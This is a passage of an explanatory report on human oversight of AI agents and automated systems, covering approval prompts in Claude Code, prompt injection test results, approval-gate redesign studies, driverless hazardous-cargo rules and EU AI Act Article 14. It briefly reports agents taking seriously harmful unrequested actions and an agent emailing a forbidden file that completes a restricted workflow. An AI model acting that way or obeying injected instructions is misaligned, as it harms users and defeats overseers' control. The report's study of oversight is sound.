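Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer manual approval, so the difference does not measure how much harm the classifier prevented.

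Responding in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. Willison is more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without the automated reviewer, so the result is evidence more about the models than about the reviewer. Willison wants independent confirmation, and would rather run agents where they cannot reach anything that could cause harm.

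Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. That is sensible if reviewers take the time to understand the change, but much less reassuring if they get the same one-line prompt that even fresh testers usually approved.

### Redesigning the approval gate

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same weakness. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer", so developers should design agents around what the person needs to judge well. They want agents to ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement and to group related changes. For important decisions, people would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate staff and make sure the person approving the work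 does not benefit from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did essentially this, and its results are far better evidence about reviewers' attention than the 97% approval rate. A company could do the same with its own programmers, as long as approving a planted command had no effect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

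They also worry that if a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work during training, tired reviewers will teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The position paper does not test whether its proposals improve detection. The proposals also overlap with Anthropic's approach more than the paper's tone suggests, since they include automated checks for anything that does not need judgement.

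*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of a redesigned prompt. It addresses a problem that no single-step approval can solve. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The redesigned prompt repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states its consequence, with links to the evidence.

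They gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different interface and had every volunteer decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
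| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts by consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The adjusted rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Half the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers had more reason to stay suspicious than a programmer who rarely sees a dangerous command.

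At 33 seconds each, 100 of the better prompts would take 55 minutes of a programmer's day, about twice as long as 100 plain ones. A programmer can spend that long on each of the few actions that matter but not on every action, so the program has to sort them first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The program then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the minor ones and sends only the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the action is recoverable.

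Letting users set rules in advance worked badly in Yan's experiment. One group set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action without setting rules.

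Hossain and colleagues propose that software block clear violations and send a person the cases in which it lacks evidence. The gate they tested blocked the unclear cases too. With two small AI models, it cut the unsafe actions carried out from 110 to 13 in 240 attacks, while the agents completed 206 legitimate tasks instead of 214. Sending the unclear cases to a person might recover some of the lost tasks, and it fits the evidence better than having a person or a classifier approve every command. People would still have to decide the hardest cases, and they would need enough time and information to do so.

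### From a coding prompt to a control room

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and automated approval lets customers run it for longer without interruption. The company designed the comparison, chose the dangerous commands and published the result to explain a product change. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small choices in the analysis to explain. But testers working on their own projects, with their own data at risk, might have blocked many more commands, or they might have been in more of a hurry and blocked fewer.

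The 13.6% figure can't be used to estimate how well operators respond to plant alarms, because an alarm is supposed to mean that something is wrong, while almost every permission prompt concerns a harmless command. A closer equivalent would be requiring an operator to approve each valve move an agent makes. An operator at Yokkaichi would have had to approve 32 to 48 moves in a shift, nearly all harmless, which approaches the 50 prompts after which testers blocked only about 5%.

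The operator would have at least ten minutes between decisions and would know the column well, so the rate could be much higher than 5%. A mistake could have much worse consequences than in programming, where people can often restore an earlier version of their files. A plant considering such a gate could measure the rate on a simulator by slipping one dangerous valve move into a shift of ordinary ones and recording whether each operator approves it.

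## Driverless transport of hazardous cargo: replacing the person on the scene

In December 2025 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which writes the US rules for moving dangerous goods, asked the public how to adapt them to trucks, trains, ships and aircraft that may have nobody on board. Its notice, *Hazardous Materials* (2025), does not authorise any driverless shipments. The current rules rely on a driver or crew member to check the cargo, stop a leak and talk to firefighters. Some of these duties are vetoes, and a remote supervisor can take over only the duties that can wait while the supervisor works out from a screen what is happening.

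Most of the automated trucks now being tested use AI to drive, as the Uber car in Tempe did. PHMSA knew of no highly automated train or ship carrying hazardous materials in the US, so the debate is based more on existing rules and predictions than on accident records.

### What a driver or attendant has to do now

The table lists some of the main duties in the federal rules. Sections numbered 397 come from the trucking safety rules, and the others come from the hazardous materials rules.

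| Duty | Section | Is it a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Attend a tank truck while it loads or unloads, normally from within 25 feet | 177.834 | Yes, if the attendant can stop the flow |
| Close the valve and shut off the power if liquefied gas escapes during unloading | 177.840 | Yes, an emergency stop |
| Check the tyres at each stop, and do not drive on until the cause of any overheating is fixed | 397.17 | Yes, before the truck moves |
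| Stay with explosives at all times, and with most other hazardous loads on a public road | 397.5 | Partly, since the attendant must be able to move the truck |
| Inspect rail cars before accepting them | 174.9 | Yes, by refusing the car |
| Keep shipping papers ready for the authorities | 177.817 | No |
| Telephone the National Response Center after a serious release | 171.15 | No |

Anyone who attends a tank truck during loading must know the cargo and the emergency procedures, and must have the authority and the means to move the truck. The last requirement implies that a stationary tanker isn't always safe where it is. A camera can monitor the loading but can't drive the tanker away from a fire at the dock.

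Under section 174.67 of the rail rules, a trained employee can monitor the unloading of a tank car from a control room, as long as the sensors monitor the car as well as a person would and signal any malfunction immediately. The control room must be at the same facility, so the employee can still walk over to the car.

Shipping papers help other people decide what to do, though they don't stop anything themselves. Firefighters, for example, need to know what is in a tank before they spray water on it, because some chemicals react violently with water.

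### What PHMSA asked

The notice (docket HM-266) is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to collect information before it proposes a rule. *Driverless Hazmat Trucking* (2026), from the trade magazine Tank Transport, rightly described it as neither an approval nor a ban.

PHMSA defines highly automated transportation systems as ones that "leverage varying degrees of automation, tailored to the system's complexity". This definition covers a delivery drone, a freight train and perhaps a truck whose driver uses automated steering. A usable rule would have to distinguish vehicles with a person on board from those without, because that determines who can carry out the duties in the table.

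The questions differ by mode of transport:

- **Road.** PHMSA asks whether to change the rule that makes the driver keep shipping papers available, and how automation would affect loading, attendance and incident reports.
- **Rail.** It asks how automated trains could meet the rules on inspecting cars and handing over cargo. It also points out that railroads must give the train crew a printed list of the cargo, which is difficult if there is no crew.
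- **Air.** It asks how to apply limits on quantity and rules on access to the cargo when no crew is aboard. Some limits on dry ice exist because the gas it gives off could suffocate the crew, a danger that disappears on a drone.
- **Water.** It asks how automated ships could meet the rules on documents and on keeping incompatible cargoes apart.

PHMSA asks how emergency responders would get information about the cargo, which events should trigger a report, and whether automated vehicles should be barred from carrying some materials. It also asks what kind of certification could replace training if a machine takes over a trained employee's job.

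PHMSA mentions that one remote pilot may monitor several drones at once, but it does not ask how many vehicles one person may supervise, how quickly that person must respond, or what a vehicle should do when the connection fails. Commenters could raise these points under the general safety questions, but PHMSA should have asked about them directly because a remote veto depends heavily on them.

Some automated deliveries of hazardous goods are already legal under separate approvals. Amazon, for example, has permission to carry items containing lithium batteries by drone. By November 2025 PHMSA had also received two applications for special permits to deliver consumer products by drone.

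### The comments

In *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the attorneys general of Illinois, eight other states and the District of Columbia call new rules premature and ask PHMSA to wait until automated vehicles have a good safety record with ordinary cargo. If PHMSA goes ahead anyway, they want a person in each road vehicle who can take control during a malfunction and talk to emergency responders. They also want a public list of the materials that automated vehicles may carry.

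A record with ordinary cargo would show how often automated trucks crash, but it would reveal very little about how well anyone handles a leak. The attorneys general partly address this by asking for tests with police and firefighters in cities, suburbs and rural areas. The NRC's timed exercises for nuclear plant crews could be a model for these tests.

The attorneys general also cite the freight train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, forcing about 2,000 residents to evacuate. Automatic detectors warned the crew about an overheated wheel bearing too late. This is good evidence against relying on detectors alone, but having a crew on board did not prevent the derailment, even though investigators found that they had handled the train properly.

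The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, argued that automated vehicles "will never fully replicate human-operated vehicles". It opposes letting highly automated trucks carry any material listed in two tables that set the rules for warning placards. The first table covers materials that need a placard in any quantity, such as explosives and poison gas, and the second includes petrol and many other common cargoes. Such a ban would keep these trucks from carrying most hazardous loads.

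The federation also said that remote monitoring would "undoubtedly" delay the emergency response, but gave no data. Whether it would probably depends on the fault. A driver in the cab at motorway speed is unlikely to smell a leak at the back of the tank, while a gas sensor there might detect it. Once the truck has stopped, a person who can walk around it has the advantage. The attorneys general add that people at the scene can tell responders about the wind and nearby water. A sensor can easily measure the wind, but it is harder to design one that detects a ditch carrying the spill towards a stream.

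The firefighters' union took the same position on the two placard tables in 2018, when PHMSA first asked about automated vehicles. The union federation endorsed the firefighters' new comments in 2026. The fire chiefs' association was more flexible in 2018 and asked for a risk analysis of each class of material.

Companies also gave their views in 2018. Amazon wanted rules that left room for innovation, and the railroads wanted to replace paper documents with electronic ones and to let automated systems notify responders instantly. PHMSA summarises the tank truck carriers' position as "operator-neutral", meaning that automated and human drivers should meet the same safety standards. But Bulk Transporter reported that year that the carriers considered it critical for a driver to attend hazardous loads at all times. The two accounts are compatible if the carriers wanted automated driving with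 a person still aboard. The carriers may have changed their position in the eight years since.

The biggest disagreement is about how to write the rules. Amazon preferred performance standards, which set a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. The attorneys general wanted detailed, enforceable requirements because the industry has no track record. Performance standards would work well for duties an inspector can test, such as closing a valve within a set number of seconds, but they are much harder to apply to judgement in a rare emergency.

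### Federal and state rules since then

PHMSA had not moved beyond the advance notice when the U.S. Department of Transportation published *America Leads* (2026), a national strategy for automated vehicles, in September. The strategy creates no binding obligations, as Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. It promises voluntary guidance on remote operations and a framework for how emergency responders should deal with automated trucks.

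*What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the federal trucking regulator is drafting separate rules for automated trucks. In 2019, the regulator asked whether to restrict or prohibit hazardous loads in fully automated trucks, and most respondents supported restrictions. According to PHMSA's notice, the question is still under consideration, so the process could end in a federal ban.

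The trucking regulator has already let equipment take over one of the driver's roadside duties. Drivers of stopped trucks normally put out warning triangles, but a five-year exemption lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons instead. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that an association of owner-operators questioned whether the beacons are as safe as the triangles.

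California opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks in April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules exclude loads that need hazardous materials placards, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. They also exclude bulk liquids in tanks, including non-hazardous ones such as milk. The state has barred automated vehicles from carrying hazardous materials, with very limited exceptions, since 2018.

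By August, California had given test permits to the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak, and the Teamsters union had sued over the rules (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

### Remote oversight at motorway speed

Suppose a driverless tanker is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) when a sensor detects gas escaping from a valve. The truck alerts a remote supervisor, who decides to stop it. The times in the table are invented, and the truck brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for a heavy load of liquid.

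| Step | Time taken | Distance travelled so far |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the sensor confirms the leak | 2 seconds | 58 metres |
| Transmission: the alert and video reach the supervisor | 0.5 seconds | 73 metres |
| Understanding: the supervisor works out what is happening | 10 seconds | 363 metres |
| Command: the supervisor chooses to stop the truck | 2 seconds | 421 metres |
| Transmission: the command reaches the truck | 0.5 seconds | 435 metres |
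| Effect: the truck brakes to a standstill | 9.7 seconds | 575 metres |

The truck travels more than half a kilometre before it stops. A perfect network would shorten that distance by only 29 metres, while halving the time the supervisor needs to understand the scene would shorten it by 145 metres. A clear display could therefore help more than a faster connection. It should show the cargo, the location, the traffic and the truck's next planned manoeuvre.

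Ten seconds may be optimistic for someone who was looking at another truck, and it is far too long to prevent most collisions. Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so on this timeline a remote supervisor would still have been studying the video at impact. Automatic braking should handle imminent collisions, while a remote veto is better suited to slower problems, such as a small leak, a warm brake or a closed road ahead.

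The truck could also start braking as soon as it confirms the leak, and come to rest after about 198 metres unless the supervisor cancels the stop. It would then stop even if the supervisor is slow or absent, which is an improvement only where it can stop safely.

Trains may need much more room to stop. The attorneys general quote a rail union's complaint that self-driving railcars took "unreasonably long distances to come to a stop" during testing.

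### Lost connections and busy supervisors

A driverless truck cannot immediately detect that it has lost contact with its supervisor. If the control centre sends a signal every second and the truck treats five missed signals as a lost connection, a truck moving at 104 km/h travels about 145 metres before it reacts. Nobody can stop it remotely during that time. Because no operator is on board to take over, the truck needs an automatic fallback, such as driving to the next lay-by.

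Both the attorneys general and the union federation worry about rural areas with poor mobile coverage, but a crash can cut the connection anywhere. If it breaks the truck's antenna, the supervisor loses the video and the ability to send commands, and responders may lose the electronic shipping papers too. These safeguards share a point of failure, as an alarm and a controller do when they read the same sensor.

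The union federation wants to keep printed emergency information on board. The attorneys general want a telephone line that a person answers at all hours and an identification number on the vehicle that responders can read from a distance. These precautions are cheap. A printed sheet in a marked box on the outside of the truck would work without any connection, but it could burn, so it makes sense to have both paper and electronic copies.

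One person may also have to supervise several trucks. Suppose each truck needs the supervisor's attention for three minutes an hour, or 5% of the time, and the trucks' problems are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of the other trucks needs attention when a given truck calls for help is:

Chance that the supervisor is busy = 1 − 0.95^(number of trucks − 1)

When a truck needs help, the chance that the supervisor is already busy with another is 5% with two trucks, 19% with five and 37% with ten. If the supervisor is halfway through a three-minute problem, the next truck has to wait 90 seconds, in which it would travel 2.6 kilometres at full speed.

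The trucks' problems are not independent, because a snowstorm or a network failure could make all ten call for help at once, much like an alarm flood in a control room. A company therefore has to staff for the worst few minutes as well as the average workload.

Quiet shifts are risky too, because a remote supervisor can become complacent, as safety drivers have even while sitting in the car. The truck should therefore raise an alarm for anything the supervisor must act on, so the supervisor doesn't have to spot it on a video screen.

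### Who can stop the truck on the road

A police officer can wave a human driver to the side of the road. The attorneys general want automated trucks to recognise emergency lights and respond to an officer trying to pull them over. They also ask who would find out when an inspector orders a repair, and how that person would keep the truck from driving off before the repair is done.

California now makes companies answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. Local officials can also set a digital boundary, or geofence, to keep vehicles out of an emergency area. Thirty seconds is reasonable if a parked truck is blocking a fire engine, but a truck at 65 mph travels 870 metres in that time, and the person who answers still has to understand the problem.

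Such conflicts already occur with driverless vehicles in general. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the federal vehicle safety regulator had warned about interference with emergency operations, and that a bill in response would require emergency hotlines and geofencing.

An emergency stop button on the outside of the truck would be faster than a phone call once the truck is stationary or moving slowly. It would keep the truck from driving into a firefighter or pulling away with a hose attached. But if anyone can press it, a thief could use it to stop and rob a truck full of explosives. A compromise would be to leave the button unlocked at the depot, where staff control access, and to lock it on the road behind a cover that responders can open.

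Responders may also need to move the truck after stopping it. The attorneys general want them trained to unlock and operate automated vehicles and disconnect their batteries. This training matters more for a tanker than for a taxi, because leaving a tanker where it is could be more dangerous than moving it.

A regulator can stop a whole fleet, but much more slowly. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Such a ban can prevent further accidents, but it doesn't help with a truck that is already leaking.

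### When stopping is the wrong choice

"When in doubt, stop" is a sensible rule for a delivery robot on a pavement, but it can be a bad one for a petrol tanker.

Suppose the tanker is 400 metres into a two-kilometre tunnel when a sensor reports an overheating wheel. If it stops, it leaves a flammable load next to a possible fire, with cars trapped behind it. If it slows to 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), it can drive the remaining 1,600 metres in 107 seconds. A wheel fire that takes five minutes to threaten the tank would then threaten it in the open, where people can get away and firefighters can reach it. If the alarm is false, driving out does almost no harm, while stopping would have blocked the tunnel.

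If the truck's cameras have failed instead, stopping is probably better, because driving for another 107 seconds without them could cause a crash in the tunnel. The right response depends on what is uncertain, so responding to every uncertainty in the same way will sometimes be wrong.

A supervisor may not be able to help a truck inside a tunnel, because the tunnel can block the signal. Deciding whether to enter is safer before the entrance, where the truck can still stop easily and wait safely. At this approval gate, the truck could check its wheels, cameras and connection, confirm that traffic is moving at the far end, and ask for approval if anything looks wrong.

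Under the federal rule on fires, section 397.11, a driver may not take hazardous materials near an open fire without first making sure that the truck can pass it safely without stopping. The rule also forbids parking the truck within 300 feet (91 metres) of an open fire.

At 65 mph, a truck that takes one second to react needs about 169 metres to stop. If it detects a roadside fire 300 metres ahead, it can stop 131 metres short, farther from the fire than the parking rule requires. If it detects the fire only 100 metres ahead, braking would slow it as it passed the flames and stop it 69 metres beyond them. In that case, it should keep going if the road is clear.

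Even with 300 metres of warning, the truck cannot wait for its supervisor's command and should start braking immediately. In the earlier timeline, the command arrives 13 seconds after the truck sends its alert, but at full speed the truck would reach the fire in just over ten seconds. Once the truck has stopped a safe distance away, the supervisor has time to ask the fire service whether it should pass, wait or turn back.

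## Legal duties to allow a stop: the EU AI Act and chemical plant rules

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to build "high-risk" AI systems so that a person can override and stop them. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. California already requires refineries to let certain workers shut down a dangerous process, whatever is controlling it. A plant that lets an AI agent move its valves needs both a working stop control and clear permission for operators to use it, because they may hesitate without that permission.

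### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops and sells the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the Fadhili gas plant were in Europe, Yokogawa would be the provider and Aramco the deployer.

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. In Anthropic's test, 910 of 1,053 people approved a dangerous command, so a provider would now struggle to argue that careless approval is unforeseeable.

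Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore supply a switch for manual control and leave the plant to make sure that someone is watching.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each point to an agent in a gas plant.

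| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in a gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | See the agent's next moves and the conditions it was trained for |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Practise with an agent that sometimes fails |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Tell a command to open a valve from a sensor reading that the valve is open |
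| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Take over a valve and move it by hand |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | Disconnect the agent and hand the unit to a fallback controller |

Point (b) is the Act's provision on automation bias, and it is weak. The provider has to enable awareness of this bias, and a warning in the manual might be enough. In the life-support experiment, most students who had only a warning still overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. Practice with failures worked much better, but Article 14 does not mention practice.

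Point (d) is stronger because the overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". But the article does not specify how long the override must last. MCAS, for example, could act again five seconds after the pilots overrode it. A regulator could still argue that such a system violates paragraph 1, which requires that people be able to oversee it effectively.

Under point (e), the stop must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", where "the system" means the AI system, not the plant. If an operator disconnects an agent that has just opened a valve too far, the agent halts but the vessel keeps draining. The cutout switches on Ethiopian 302 had the same limitation, since they stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where it was. The text does not spell out whether "safe state" includes the equipment that the AI controls, but a sensible reading would include it,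 and a provider should design for that.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on them. It is the only part of the article that sets a minimum number of people, and it does not apply to industrial plants.

### What the deployer has to arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the deployer's main duties under the EU AI Act, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At Yokkaichi, operators were unsure of their authority and phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. A deployer that took this duty seriously would settle whether operators may stop the agent before it is switched on.

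The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The company exercises this veto, and doing so may take days. It protects against known flaws, but the operator still needs an override to deal with a valve that is already moving.

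Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That may be too short to record how operators respond to a reliable agent's mistakes. If an agent makes one serious mistake every two years, six months of logs will usually contain none. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

### What the law leaves open

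Neither article sets a response time or requires anything like the NRC's timing test for nuclear plant crews. Under Article 14, a provider could supply a stop button that works within a second, even if a fault would cause a leak in five minutes and an operator would need ten to diagnose it.

Article 14 also does not require proof that overseers catch faults. It describes what they must be able to do, and a company can document each ability without testing whether they notice a planted fault. The article sets no equivalent of the one-in-ten failure rate that process engineers assume for an operator's response to an alarm, and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee or for how long without a break.

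Some of this vagueness is justified. The same article covers lifts, medical devices and software that ranks job applicants, so no single response time would suit them all. Legislators can leave the numbers to technical standards for each industry, but nobody has yet produced a standard for human oversight of AI in chemical plants with legal force under the Act.

### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

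Industrial AI can fall under Article 14 in two ways. One is through the law on regulated products, which include pressure equipment, lifts, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules.

The EU AI Act also treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list of critical infrastructure. A plant that cleans natural gas might count as part of the gas supply, but its AI would still have to be a safety component.

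*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, tightened the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or convenience does not qualify. An AI system sold as an optimiser is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

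The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples of AI with a safety purpose, such as a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. It also gives examples of AI that is dangerous if it fails, including a system that times a lift's doors. The maker may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a malfunction could injure someone.

The examples for infrastructure are harder to reconcile. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* accordingly counts an AI pressure sensor in a water network as a safety component, but not a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of it. It also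 counts an AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about shutdowns, but not one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, although in practice the two could be the same software.

It also excludes an AI that warns grid operators of coming outages, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning leaves out missed warnings. After two years of good warnings, operators may take silence to mean that the grid is fine. The exclusion is right only if operators keep checking the grid as if they had no warning system, and the experiments since 1993 give little reason to expect that they will.

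### A controller that only saves energy

Suppose a chemical company in the EU installs an AI controller that adjusts valves to use less steam. The maker's instructions describe it only as an energy optimiser. Saving steam is not a safety purpose, so the question is whether the controller's failure would endanger anyone.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though the AI's purpose is efficiency. An AI that only schedules heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill. By the same logic, a controller that can overfill a vessel of toxic liquid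 looks like a safety component, while one that only suggests a cheaper production schedule does not.

The company might answer that its safety instrumented system would shut the unit down before the vessel overflowed. The draft gives this argument some support, because the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility. But it also defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and a controller can increase the hazard even when a good shutdown system stands behind it. In the earlier example of layer of protection analysis, one dangerous upset every ten years led to one accident in 10,000 years. If the AI's mistakes add two upsets every ten years and the safeguards stay the same:

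Accident frequency = (0.1 + 0.2) per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0003 per year

The accident is still rare but now three times as likely. A steadier process could equally reduce the number of upsets, so the company would need data from its own unit to know whether the risk had risen or fallen. The draft does not specify how large an increase in risk counts.

Even a dangerous controller is high-risk only if it is also part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The law on pressure equipment covers vessels and boilers, whereas a chemical plant as a whole is not on the list of products. That makes the way the company buys the controller surprisingly important:

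| AI system | Safety component? | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a cheaper production schedule | No | No |
| Predicts runaway pressure in a vessel and shuts it down | Yes, by purpose | Yes, if the vessel needs an outside assessment |
| Saves steam by moving valves on a boiler, and comes with the boiler | Yes, if a failure could burst it | Yes, if the boiler needs an outside assessment |
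| Saves steam by moving valves across a whole unit through the plant's control system | Yes, if a failure could release the contents | Unclear, because the unit may not be a regulated product |

The controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili most resemble the last row. The draft says that an add-on, a software update or a remote service can be high-risk, so selling the AI separately does not in itself exempt it. But the add-on must still belong to a regulated product. Article 14 therefore may not cover the AI agents with the most control over toxic material, even though it covers an AI that times lift doors. The Commission could fix this by including a process-plant example in the final guidelines.

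The same guidelines also cover connected AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If so, a plant operator could not avoid the rules just by splitting one controller into several agents.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the bodies to assess and supervise AI systems.

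Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells the first unit of a controller in July 2028 can still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting Article 14.

An AI controller may not stay identical for long, though. The Yokkaichi system received a new version within months of its first run, and makers may retrain a controller for each plant. If retraining counts as a significant change to the design, fewer controllers will keep the exemption. A plant may also be tempted to delay a safety improvement to keep its exemption.

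In May 2026, before the amendment, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission must also write separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and by August 2027 it must explain how to combine those requirements with existing product law.

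Standards will probably matter more in practice. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

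One of the unfinished standards covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's listing of the draft, gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments. DIN describes the draft as applying across sectors and intended mainly for companies that sell AI systems or put them into service, so it is unlikely to specify how long an operator needs to diagnose a stuck valve. A plant could take its timing test from nuclear regulation and its reliability figures from IEC 61511, but neither would give the plant a presumption of compliance with Article 14.

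### The link to the Machinery Regulation

Under the 2026 amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes factory robots. The EU instead told the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers had complained of overlapping rules, and a single set of rules should be easier to follow.

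The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so a factory that uses a high-risk robot will get a machine designed for oversight, but the AI Act will not oblige the factory to assign a competent overseer with authority to stop it. Ordinary workplace safety law may require one, though it was not written with AI in mind.

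Machinery law is more precise than Article 14 about how a stop must work. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The stop must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. An MCAS built to that rule would have stayed off after the pilots' first correction, although aircraft have their own rules, and a permanent stop after one touch of the trim switch might have been wrong for them. The oversight standard could adopt the principle that an agent stays stopped until a person lets it start again.

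### Who may stop a process

California rewrote its safety rules for oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in August 2012, where staff had kept a unit running while they investigated a leaking pipe. The new rules, section 5189.1 of the state's workplace safety regulations, took effect in October 2017. They require refineries to have procedures that give workers three kinds of authority:

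- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that it be partly or completely shut down because of a process safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

A contractor who sees a leak can therefore walk away from the job but cannot shut down the unit. That restriction makes sense, because a badly timed shutdown can itself cause an accident and the operator in charge knows more about the state of the process. However, the usefulness of the contractor's warning then depends on how the operator responds.

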